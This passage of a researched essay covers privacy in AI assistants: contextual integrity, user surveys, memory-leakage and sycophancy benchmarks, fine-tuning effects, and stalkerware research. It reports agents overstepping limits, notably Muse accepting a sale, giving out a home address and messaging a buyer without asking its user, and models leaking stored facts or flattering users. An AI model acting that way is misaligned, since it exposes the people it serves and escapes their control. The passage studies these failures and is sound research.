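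If privacy is control, the answer depends on who should have that control. Services usually ask only the account holder, who typed the story willingly, so by that standard nothing is wrong. A better version gives control to the friend, which accounts for the fact that nobody asked her. But then the user would also need her permission to discuss the story with a counsellor. By the same rule, patients would need their mothers' permission before telling a doctor about breast cancer in the family, which few people think is necessary.

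In Nissenbaum's terms, the friend is the subject, the user is the sender, the recipient is an assistant run by a company, and the information is a relapse that the friend disclosed in confidence. A confidence between friends probably leaves some room to seek advice, because friends are supposed to help each other. So the user hasn't necessarily done anything wrong by asking, and a good deal depends on what happens to the information afterwards.

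In a temporary chat that creates no memories, the user's question is not so different from a call to an anonymous helpline. If the assistant instead saves the friend's name and her relapse, and mentions them when the user is planning a party with mutual friends, it breaks her confidence and does nothing for her. Leaving out her name would have avoided most of the risk without making the advice much worse. (What the friend could demand from the user or the provider is a further question.)

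This answer is more useful than the other two because it identifies what the user or the service could change. But it relies on a guess about what the friend would have accepted, because people have no long-standing customs about telling secrets to software.

### Custom, and who gets to change it

Nissenbaum's critics mostly attack this reliance on custom. She concedes in *Privacy in Context* that the comparison with existing norms is "inherently conservative", since it flags any departure from established practice. She replies that long-established norms get the benefit of the doubt but can still be overridden, and she favours them because she presumes they represent a settled compromise between many interests. She grants that critics may find this naive, since customs often suit powerful people, and hopes that the later evaluation will expose the bad ones. Van de Poel (2022) argues in *Socially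 Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that this conservatism may still cause trouble when a technology raises new kinds of moral problem.

Slow change in norms is probably a bigger worry for assistants. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that companies can shift norms in steps too small for anyone to notice, and that each accepted step then becomes the standard for judging the next. Nissenbaum had seen this problem and hoped that well-established contexts would stop it.

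OpenAI's looser default for connected health data looks like one of these steps. A defender of the theory could answer that the purposes of medicine don't change when the defaults do. If patients withhold information because they fear exposure, their care suffers whatever the default is. But an analyst reaches that argument only after noticing a departure from established norms, so the analyst should compare the new default with how people handled health information before assistants, not with last year's version of the product.

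### A confidant without settled norms

Nissenbaum once judged search engines by the norms of public libraries, which keep borrowers' records confidential. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, objects that under Nissenbaum's own theory, norms get their authority from the context that shaped them, so they have no clear authority in another. The choice of comparison can also determine the result. An analyst who started from the open-access norms of newspapers and television, which are also public sources of knowledge, might find nothing to flag. Diamantis adds that the library comparison could backfire, because libraries check people's identity before issuing a card, and Google could cite that practice to demand a driving licence before each search.

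Assistants resemble even more things, including secretaries, therapists, diaries and search engines. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a secretary expects it to read the post, while someone who thinks of it as a therapist expects strict confidentiality. Prégent concludes that people can use the theory to judge such disruptive technologies only in retrospect, once new norms have formed.

Nissenbaum had already conceded that some practices have no reasonable precedent. For these, she said, the analyst can map the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. This is workable, but it loses the main advantage of starting from custom, which is that the analyst doesn't have to settle every moral question from scratch.

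The objection is also weaker for flows involving doctors, landlords and friends, because norms for them already exist. A landlord is no more entitled to a tenant's diagnosis when software writes the message. Diamantis notes that Nissenbaum similarly refused to treat social networking sites as a new context with its own rules. Settled norms are missing mainly for what the assistant and its provider may learn, keep and use.

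### When people disagree

People can also disagree about the norms of old contexts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US librarians had a professional code that promised confidentiality, but the new Patriot Act let the government get borrowing records. Prégent argues that reasonable people could take either as the prevailing norm. Appealing to a context's purposes may not settle such disputes, because people disagree about those too. Nissenbaum describes the aims of US health care as relieving suffering and curing illness, but Prégent points out that somebody could make a good case that it mainly serves market values such as efficiency.

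Diamantis, a law professor, expects companies to exploit this vagueness in court. They can pay for the best experts, and after a defeat they can try again with a slightly different product. Individuals can't easily reopen a case they have lost, and the practice they objected to may become normal in the meantime. Diamantis doesn't propose a better theory and accepts that contextual integrity may be the best available. The argument is strongest against using it as a legal test. It matters less for someone designing an assistant, who can have the assistant leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user first.

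Some disagreement may come from vague questions. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people's judgements varied with all five parameters. People could interpret a description in different ways if it left out some of the parameters.

### What ChatGPT users accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied this kind of survey to ChatGPT. Each of 300 users in the United States read 30 short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations had gone to an outside organisation, and rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details, such as the recipient (e.g. a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company), its purpose, the topic of the conversations, and whether the user knew about the collection.

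Respondents mostly disapproved. The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The recipient made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose, the topic or the country. Only three details clearly lowered the appropriateness rating:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the user about the collection, compared with asking for consent first | −4.2 |
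| Identifying details stayed in | −2.0 |
| The conversations were not anonymous | −1.4 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about procedural safeguards, especially informed consent, than about who gets the data. Their results support a narrower claim, that people care about knowing the data is being collected. Telling users about the collection without asking them scored only 0.4 points below asking for consent, a difference that could easily be chance. The safeguards also didn't make the sharing acceptable. When a hospital received anonymous conversations with the user's consent and the identifying details removed, the estimated rating was still only about 41.

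The survey was not a good test of Nissenbaum's theory, though the results seem to count against it because the recipient and the type of information are two of her five parameters. She would expect conversations about health to suit a hospital better than conversations about work do. The researchers measured the average effect of each detail across all the others, which can hide this kind of match. Random combinations also produced some odd scenarios, such as a charity that collects people's legal questions to personalise advertising. Respondents may simply have disliked their conversations leaving ChatGPT at all. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate more complex flows.

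In the same survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and most of them chose "sensitive". Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less so than text messages and phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness and 35% about their finances. Tran and colleagues see a gap between what people say and what they do, but it may be smaller than they suggest, because a person can sensibly tell ChatGPT something sensitive and still object to it being passed on. On average, though, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, so some evidently knew they were taking a risk.

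They were much less willing to give a chatbot access to their other accounts. When asked whether they would share their email in return for more personalised answers, they averaged 16.6 out of 100. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the average only to 24.7. The researchers added these questions after registering their original plan, and the respondents answered in 2025, before Muse or dots existed. Some may have connected their inboxes since then, having seen what an agent can do with one. The survey also asked only inbox owners, not the people who had written to them.

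## Whether assistants pass stored facts to the wrong people

The message telling a landlord about a tenant's depression was made up. To find out how often assistants write such messages, researchers must decide whether each stored fact belongs in a message to each recipient. Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta did this on a large scale for CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether a model with a full memory follows contextual integrity.

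### How CIMemories works

The researchers invented ten people. Software gave each one a name, age and address, and a language model wrote facts about three events in the person's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. The facts covered nine areas, including health, money, housing and legal matters. Each person had 147 facts on average, all phrased like an assistant's saved memories.

The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan from a bank's loan officer. About 45 of them applied to each person. That makes roughly 67,000 combinations of a fact and a task, far too many for people to label cheaply, so GPT-5 labelled them. It played three roles taken from Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy: someone who distrusts organisations, someone who weighs costs and benefits, and someone who doesn't much mind. GPT-5 answered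 ten times in each role, and the researchers kept a label only if the answers were unanimous. For the average task, this left about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should not contain. The researchers left the other 56 or so, which were unclear, out of the scores.

Each tested model received all of a person's memories and an instruction to write a complete message to the recipient. It wrote five versions for each task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts that each version stated in full.

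The researchers calculated two scores from these lists. Violation is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included, averaged over tasks. In symbols, let R(y, a) be 1 if message y states fact a, and 0 otherwise. Let W(a) be the tasks for which fact a should stay out of the message, and N(t) the facts that task t needs. If the model writes n messages per task:

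Violation@n = average over facts a of [the largest R(y, a) among all n messages for every task in W(a)]

Completeness = average over tasks t of [the average R(y, a) over the facts a in N(t)]

The violation score leaves out any fact that is never inappropriate to share. It is also a worst-case measure, so a fact counts as leaked even if it leaks only once. Suppose a user has four stored facts and the assistant writes 200 messages. If the assistant tells the landlord about the user's depression in one message and leaks nothing else, the violation score is 25%, because one of the four facts leaked.

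Neither score means much alone, because a model could avoid all violations by writing blank messages, or get a perfect completeness score by pasting in the entire memory.

### What the models revealed

| Model | Violation, five runs per task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
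| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between privacy and completeness, since GPT-4o leaked the least and was the least complete, while Qwen-3 32B leaked the most and was among the most complete. The other models don't fit this pattern very well. GPT-5 was almost as complete as Qwen-3 32B but had little more than a third as many violations, so a model can leak less without being much less useful.

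Some of the leaks were serious. One message to a company's benefits coordinator included the user's divorce case number. Another, sent to a landlord during a lease negotiation, revealed that the state had suspended the user's nursing licence. A message to an emergency room, meant to explain symptoms, mentioned legal fees and a withheld bonus.

More often, the models drew on the right area of the user's life but failed to separate the necessary details from the unnecessary ones. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it gave about 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness contributes to this, because a model can seem more helpful by including everything.

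### Why asking for privacy didn't help much

The researchers tried three extra instructions on GPT-5. The mildest stressed getting the task done, the middle one asked for only necessary information, and the strictest allowed only facts without which the purpose could not be achieved. Stricter wording reduced both violations and completeness, while the mildest wording increased both.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that both scores moved up or down together, which is weaker than their description of sharing "everything or nothing". An instruction could plausibly have this effect because "Leave out private information" doesn't specify which of two medical facts a doctor needs to know. A model that can't work this out can only follow the instruction by saying less about everything.

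Larger Qwen-3 models did better on both scores, but the gains levelled off as size increased. A version of Qwen-3 30B that reasoned before answering leaked less than the ordinary version and was about as complete.

### How small leaks add up

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the stored facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. When it did each of the forty tasks five times, it leaked 25.1%. For a user with 147 stored facts, that is roughly 14 facts after 40 messages and 37 after 200.

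A simple formula shows how a rare mistake becomes a likely one. If each message has a chance p of revealing a particular fact, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant has a 1% chance of leaking a stored fact in each message, the chance that it leaks the fact at least once in 200 messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 0.1% per message, it is 18%. Keeping the risk below 5% over 200 messages would require a chance of less than about 1 in 3,900 per message.

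Leaks probably aren't independent across real messages, because the risk is likely to differ a lot between users. Suppose one user in ten has stored facts and habits that produce a leak in 10% of messages, and the other nine never have one. The average is still 1% per message, but after 200 messages only about 10% of users have had a leak, not 87%, and those users have had about twenty each.

GPT-5's leaks were also uneven across facts. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking each time GPT-5 went through the tasks, about 40% of facts (1 − 0.904⁵) would leak at least once in five runs. If the same facts leaked every time, the total would stay at 9.6%. The actual total was 25.1%, so some facts leak much more readily than others, but chance also affects which ones leak in each run.

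Other factors could lower or raise the risk. A user who notices the first leak can delete the memory, which may prevent the next one. But the store of memories also grows over time. When the researchers added more facts that a task shouldn't reveal, while keeping the number of necessary facts the same, GPT-5's violations rose steadily. An assistant with three years of history may therefore be more likely to leak something in each message than it was in its first month.

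### How far to trust these scores

GPT-5 wrote the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score. The researchers defend using a model for labeling by citing earlier work in which models either agreed with people about what was private or were more cautious. If GPT-5 was too cautious, some of the "violations" are messages that most people would accept. Requiring agreement from all three roles, including the one least concerned about privacy, reduces this problem. But it also removed the facts people would disagree about, which made up more than a third of the facts for the average task.

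The leak count is probably also too low because DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact only if the message stated all of it, so even a strong hint might not count. The people were synthetic, with unusually eventful lives. Each model wrote a single message without tools, and no user read it before it went out.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading companies have since released newer ones. Huang and colleagues' InferPriv test is the closest to an update. Its privacy prompt sharply reduced how often models named a private fact, so newer models seem to follow such instructions better than GPT-5 did. But InferPriv's tasks were easier than those in CIMemories because they never required the private fact. In CIMemories, a model must reveal seven facts and hold back 84 others.

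### When a memory spoils the answer

An assistant can also use a stored fact where it doesn't belong when talking only to its user. This reveals nothing to outsiders, but it may make the advice worse.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that a user has bought and held bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the assistant can reasonably skip the basics. If the user asks what to invest in, the note shows what they have done before but not whether bitcoin is a good investment for them now. An assistant that recommends more bitcoin because of the note is flattering the user. If the user wants help with a CV, the note is irrelevant.

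Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models for both kinds of mistake. They call the irrelevant use of a memory from another area of life "cross-domain leakage", and the flattery "memory-induced sycophancy". They wrote 200 cases for each, plus 100 in which the model ought to use a memory. The table gives the failure rates for some of the models:

| Model | Leakage between areas of life | Flattery | Failure to use a helpful memory |
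|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These failure rates differ from what a user would see in daily life, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed. They argue that their flattery cases still come close to the risk in real use, but this is hard to accept given that they chose those cases for producing failures.

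When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level, so the models were responding to particular memories and not just adding personal details everywhere. Flattery also fell substantially when the researchers turned memory off.

Liu and Ding tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 300 factual questions from another benchmark, each paired with a stored preference that might bias the answer. The model got 75% right with no memory and 56% right with the memories in its prompt. In another set of questions, a stored claim contradicted evidence supplied with the question, and the model followed the memory 92% of the time. Without the memory system, it was never misled. These questions were also meant to invite errors, but here the same model answered them with and without memory, so the difference is probably due to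 the memories.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to give the model only memories whose wording resembles the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this with increasingly strict similarity thresholds, and also tried having a second model choose which memories to pass on. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the memories and sorted them under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule". The sorting model could add its own headings, such as "Family".

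Both teams used the PersistBench cases, though not the same set of models. The table shows average failure rates before and after each repair:

| Repair | Leakage | Flattery | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest similarity threshold | 50% to 0% | 88% to 14% | 20% to 97% |
| A second model chooses | 50% to 31% | Almost unchanged | 19% to 27% |
| Memories under headings | Down 8.8 points from 56% | 96.5% to about 95% | 23% to 21% |

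The strict threshold stops leakage by more or less turning memory off. Headings did not reduce usefulness, but models using them still failed almost half of the leakage cases.

The benefit of headings may also depend on the model. Hannoon and colleagues found that leakage in DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 69% to 55% with headings. Liu and Ding tried headings alone on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and detected no significant improvement. Hannoon and colleagues also point out that a PersistBench case has at most 16 memories, while a real user may have hundreds.

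Liu and Ding's own approach separates two decisions that most systems leave to the model: which memories to admit to the prompt, and how to present them. In the more detailed of their two designs, a separate model first reads the question and all the memories the search found, then splits each memory into parts. "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest", for example, contains a preference and a factual claim. The model labels each part, for instance as a verified fact or as only the user's opinion. Ordinary code with fixed rules then decides whether each part may be used, and for what. The model that writes the answer never receives the parts that the rules exclude.

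With this design, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average failure rate over four kinds of task fell from 46.2% to 37.4%. Most of the gain came from the factual questions, where failures fell from 45% to 20% and accuracy returned to about what it was without memory. But the model failed more often to apply a preference when it should have, in 20% of cases, up from 14.7%. Before the experiment, Liu and Ding had set a target of at least a 10-point improvement, with no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. They missed both parts, with an improvement of 8.8 points and a loss of 6.

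Keeping a memory out of the prompt seems to work better than warning the model about it. Liu and Ding first left the memories in, with notes on how much each should influence the answer, and the model failed 42.5% of leakage cases. When they removed the low-scoring memories and changed nothing else, it failed 25%. Two ways of labelling the admitted memories produced no reliable difference. When a stored claim contradicted the evidence, the model was still misled at least 82% of the time under every design that kept memories in the prompt.

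All these experiments tested answers to the user, not messages to landlords or employers. The closest to a test of contextual integrity used 180 pairs of questions. In each pair, a memory suited one question but not the other, for example because the second question was about a different person. Liu and Ding's design got both right in 35.6% of pairs, compared with 32.8% for ranking memories by relevance and 31.1% for including them all, so it had no clear advantage.

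### Training that makes a model less discreet

Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model worse at keeping information in its proper setting, even when no example contains an obvious breach of privacy.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and wrote two equally effective answers to each. In the cautious version, the assistant asked before looking through emails or files. In the proactive version, it decided for itself what to look at and use. The researchers then trained copies of the same models on one version or the other and tested them on unrelated situations.

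The proactive training reduced accuracy relative to the original models by an average of 70% on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an agent must decide what to disclose, and by 15% on CIMemories. GPT-4o-mini lost 98% of its accuracy on PrivacyLens. The cautious training made almost no difference on either benchmark, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

The researchers also used ordinary public datasets, which helps answer a possible objection that the proactive examples weren't harmless because they trained the model not to ask. Training on conversations about emotional experiences cut PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and training on customer support chats cut it by 17% to 19%. Even computer code that printed its internal variables had an effect of about this size, perhaps because it trained the model to treat anything available as fine to display. School maths problems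 had almost no effect.

A company could easily miss the problem. After training on the emotional conversations or the support chats, the models' scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by no more than 2%, and their general knowledge held up.

Goel and colleagues found partial remedies. Removing the most damaging tenth of the emotional conversations reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24% to 15%. Mixing equal amounts of cautious and proactive examples reduced its loss from 98% to 65%.

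The experiment covered older models and only one common fine-tuning method, so its results don't show that Muse or dots have this weakness. But they give providers a reason to check for it, because a personal agent that constantly asks permission is annoying, and training it to ask less often would resemble the proactive version of the experiment.

### A home address and a bank balance

In autumn 2026, reporters described two cases in which agents disclosed real users' information. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late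 at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

This happened because Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Meta had said that Muse asks before sensitive actions, but here Muse evidently relied on the standing permission instead. Muse also made a simpler mistake with another item, suggesting to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error.

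CIMemories would probably not have counted sharing the address as a violation. A buyer who is collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go, so including the address would have raised the completeness score. Under contextual integrity, the recipient and the type of information were fine, but the transmission principle was wrong. Sellers normally give out their address after they have agreed to a sale and a time, and Robb had agreed to neither. Asking Robb before sending the message would have prevented this, whereas a better label for the address would not have.

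The second case involved Grok Bot, a team of agents that SpaceXAI launched in August. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported for Cybernews that Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected Grok Bot to his bank account. His balances and spending then appeared in his company's Slack messages, where his staff could see them. Ancell traced the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer.

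SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents this shared computer as an advantage because work can continue while the user is away. But an agent working in the company chat may also have access to what another agent fetched from the bank. A model that was better at judging what colleagues should know might have kept the balances out of Slack. If the bank data had been on a separate computer, the agent in Slack could not have leaked it.

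## What research on stalkerware and partner monitoring found

The leaks described so far were accidental and mostly reached outsiders. People who share a home can often see each other's information without a leak, because they know the passwords or can pick up each other's phones. Researchers were interviewing survivors of abuse about this kind of access in 2011, long before assistants kept records of their users.

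Stalkerware is software that lets one person secretly monitor another person's device. For example, a man might install a hidden app on his wife's phone that uploads her messages and location to a website where he can view them.

A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose but can also be used to monitor someone. An app for finding a lost phone is dual-use because a man could also use it to track his wife.

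Intimate partner surveillance is the deliberate monitoring of a partner or former partner, with or without their knowledge. It doesn't require a special app. For example, a man might read his wife's email every night using a password she gave him when they were dating.

Definitions of stalkerware usually mention secrecy. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, describes it as software that someone installs on a person's device without their knowledge. But finding the app may not end the monitoring. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) point out in *Thwart Me If You Can* that an abuser can take the phone and reinstall the app, or force the victim to do it.

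### What survivors described

For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They identified 27 types of attack. The table shows how often some methods of access and monitoring came up.

| What participants described | Reports among the 89 participants |
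|---|---|
| Tracking through ordinary location services | 47 |
| Passwords shared while the relationship was good | 28 |
| An abuser who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan | 27 |
| Accounts opened from elsewhere, usually with guessed passwords or security answers | 26 |
| An abuser who had bought the victim's device | 20 |
| An abuser who looked through the victim's device unobserved | 16 |
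| Suspected spyware | 15 |
| Confirmed spyware | 3 |

These figures count participants, not cases, so they don't measure prevalence. A social worker who had seen one case would count the same as one who had seen fifty. All the survivors were women, and all but one had stopped living with their abuser. The low number for confirmed spyware may be an undercount, because none of the participants had used software that could detect it. Some survivors couldn't explain how their abuser knew so much and felt that he "magically" knew where they were.

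Most of the attacks needed very little technical skill. Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface), someone who gets into an account with the correct password and then uses only the ordinary buttons and menus, so the service has no obvious sign that the wrong person is there.

An abuser who has guessed or demanded a victim's password will pass a password check. Additional security can also help the abuser. Some abusers took over accounts and set up a second login step that depended on their own phones, which made it harder for the victims to get back in. Nine survivors said their abuser had found and deleted evidence of the abuse, including a journal one woman kept on her phone.

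A British study three years later found much the same. For *Computer Misuse as a Facilitator of Domestic Abuse* (2021), Sugiura, Button and colleagues interviewed 21 providers of domestic abuse services and reviewed 146 cases from the media and 1,654 tools they found online. One provider described a man who learned his former partner's new address from her food delivery account. She had switched off location sharing but hadn't thought to change that account's password. He could then unsettle her by asking whether she had enjoyed her pizza, which the provider pointed out is hard to report to the police as a threat.

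### What people who monitor their partners tell each other

Survivors often can't say how their partners learned to monitor them. For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied people who monitor their partners by collecting more than 200,000 posts from five public forums. Two of the forums consisted almost entirely of spyware advertisements. In one of them, a single account posted most of the advertisements and another posted short replies, apparently to push the product up in search results.

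The other three forums were for people dealing with infidelity. The researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each and marked those in which someone discussed using technology to invade a partner's privacy. They also marked threads that "escalated", meaning a user made a fairly mild request and other members suggested surveillance or a more severe form of it. The last column of the table applies the sample's percentage to the whole forum.

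| Forum | All threads | Share about partner surveillance | Share of those that escalated | Implied number of surveillance threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on "investigative equipment" | 268 | 78% | 32% | about 210 |
| B, on detecting infidelity | 1,175 | 51% | 38% | about 600 |
| C, a general support group on Reddit | 11,291 | 18% | 35% | about 2,000 |

The 78% figure is the least surprising, since Forum A existed to discuss such equipment. Forum C probably held far more surveillance threads than the other two combined, even allowing for sampling error, though most of its members wanted advice on forgiving someone or moving on. The similar escalation rates suggest that a support group can push people towards surveillance about as often as a forum set up for it. In one thread, a user asked for help making sense of a discovery about their partner, and within an hour another member had listed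 several ways to spy on him. Tseng and colleagues found only a handful of threads in which members talked someone out of spying.

The posts can't show how many people followed the advice. The study also covers only public forums in English, and its data ends in 2019.

Tseng and colleagues sort the methods into four categories: tools that require physical access to the partner's things, tools that don't, coercion and trickery, and hiring a private investigator. The coercion category includes persuading a partner to give "total access" to every device and account, often as a condition of reconciling after an affair. Forum members presented refusal as proof of guilt. One of the British service providers described victims hearing the same argument from partners, who say that someone who loves them and has nothing to hide would share the password.

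A few posts were more technically sophisticated than anything survivors had reported. Some of their writers, who said they worked in computer security, shared custom tools or offered personal help. So skill matters in some cases, but one skilled person can supply it to many others. They still need access to the partner's phone, accounts or home network, which living together often provides.

### A market of mostly ordinary products

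In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the market for these tools in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*. Most of the apps they found were dual-use. Only a minority openly advertised spying, and many were for monitoring children or employees.

Apps used to monitor partners are hard to police because a virus scanner can examine an app's code but can't tell whether the person carrying the phone agreed to it. The same location app may be welcome on one phone and abusive on another. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that antivirus and anti-spyware tools were not an adequate defence.

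Later counts suggest there are many such apps, but the totals are uncertain. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) searched Google's app store in 15 languages for *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*. Jadhav and colleagues cite the survey's total as 854 dual-use apps, while another later paper cites it as 3,988 out of 51,868 examined. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online retailers that found more than 2,000 physical devices suitable for spying on a partner, many advertised for that purpose.

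### Why the usual security fails at home

Security engineers usually plan for attacks by strangers. A review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security found that the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker but almost never a domestic abuser. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, cite this review and argue that threats from partners, relatives, carers and friends ("intimate threats") violate four assumptions behind ordinary security.

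People who live together can read each other's screens and pick up each other's phones, so it isn't safe to assume that an attacker is somewhere else. They may also share a computer, a backup or, in some places, the phone itself. A Google survey reported in *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) found that 8% of smartphone users in Japan shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 73% in India. A lock screen does little to protect people from a relative who needs the code to use the phone.

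Engineers also assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim well. A spouse can answer most security questions, which are about pets, schools and mothers' maiden names. A partner may also know about the victim's health, immigration status or past mistakes, and can threaten to reveal them if the victim resists.

An intimate attacker may act out of love, fear, jealousy or several of these at once, unlike the attacker people usually assume, who wants something like money and gives up if an attack isn't worth the effort. A husband might check his wife's location both to time dinner and to see whether she is near a certain man's house. One of the British service providers had a client whose partner persuaded her to accept a tracker in case her car broke down. This mixture of care and control makes it hard to decide what monitoring is acceptable, particularly because some monitoring is part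 of looking after a small child or a parent with dementia.

Designers of security systems tend to assume that whoever controls an account is acting in the interests of the people who use it. But an abuser may pay for the phone plan, own the devices or have legal authority over the victim. In nursing homes, the relative who wants to install a camera is often the person entitled to consent to it on the resident's behalf. Someone with no formal authority can still get a partner's password by threatening violence or eviction.

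The four problems reinforce one another. Changing a password protects against somebody who knows the old one, but not against somebody who can demand the new one. (Levy and Schneier also offer advice to designers, which bears on who should be able to open an assistant's record.)

### The partner who really was cheating

Some people who check up on their partners are right to suspect an affair. Levy and Schneier mention a governor of Alabama whose texts to his lover appeared on his wife's iPad, and an internet-connected bathroom scale that sent a lover's weight to the other partner's phone. People tend to think the cheater deserved to be caught. Levy and Schneier argue that a badly designed product also violated the cheater's privacy, and that judgements about privacy shouldn't depend on what the monitoring reveals.

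A betrayed spouse may have strong reasons to want the truth, such as a risk of infection or a decision about selling the house. Those reasons might sometimes outweigh the unfaithful partner's privacy, but that privacy still matters, and saying so does not defend the affair.

A rule that excused monitoring whenever it exposed an affair would also be no help in deciding whether to monitor, because nobody knows what they will find before they look. In practice, it would let anyone who felt suspicious monitor their partner. Faithful partners would have no protection from jealous ones. Tseng and colleagues note that earlier studies identified suspicion of infidelity as a leading trigger for violence in heterosexual couples. The lover also has some claim to privacy, and many forum users wanted to find out the lover's name and address.

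### How common it is

Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected by stalkerware. Jadhav and colleagues cite a figure from Kaspersky, an antivirus company, of just over 31,000 people in 175 countries in 2023. But Kaspersky can only detect stalkerware on phones that run its software, so the true number is probably much higher. In May 2024, a leak from one vendor, mSpy, exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses, but this isn't a count of victims either, because an address may belong to someone who never installed the product.

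Surveys about snooping give much higher rates. Levy and Schneier cite one in which 31% of participants admitted to looking through another person's phone without permission in the past year, while *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) puts the share at about one in five adults. These figures include friends and relatives as well as partners, count a single glance at a message the same as months of surveillance, and presumably miss some people who don't admit to snooping.

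Levy and Schneier also cite a survey in which 85% of US domestic violence shelters had worked with survivors whose abusers had stalked them using GPS. That is the share of shelters, not survivors, and a shelter counts if it has worked with even one such client. If only 1% of survivors were tracked and each shelter had seen 200 survivors, about 87% of shelters would have met at least one who was tracked. The real rate could be far above 1%, but the survey didn't measure it.

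### What Android's defences achieved

Google banned stalkerware from its app store in October 2020 and has added privacy protections to most of Android's recent versions. To test whether these protections worked, Jadhav and colleagues analysed 8,428 stalkerware samples collected up to December 2022. About 91% of the samples could track location and 70% could read text messages. They found that stalkerware makers had responded to Android's changes, mostly by giving customers more detailed instructions, and saw little evidence that the apps had lost capabilities.

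The main reason is that Android asks whoever is holding the phone for permission. This protects users from apps they don't trust, but an abuser installing stalkerware agrees to every request. Google also can't simply remove the features that let one app read what another shows on the screen, because some disabled people depend on them.

The results are less decisive for newer versions of Android. Of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later, 136 (41%) could still record whom the user called, which Jadhav and colleagues treat as a sign that a new restriction had failed. The practice clearly continued, but the share across the whole collection was 54%, so the restriction may have had some effect, or the newer apps may just have been different. Only eight samples were built for Android 13. The study doesn't cover Android 14 and later, which restrict screen-reading by apps from outside the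 official store, and the researchers expect those changes to matter more.

### Parental-control apps that hide

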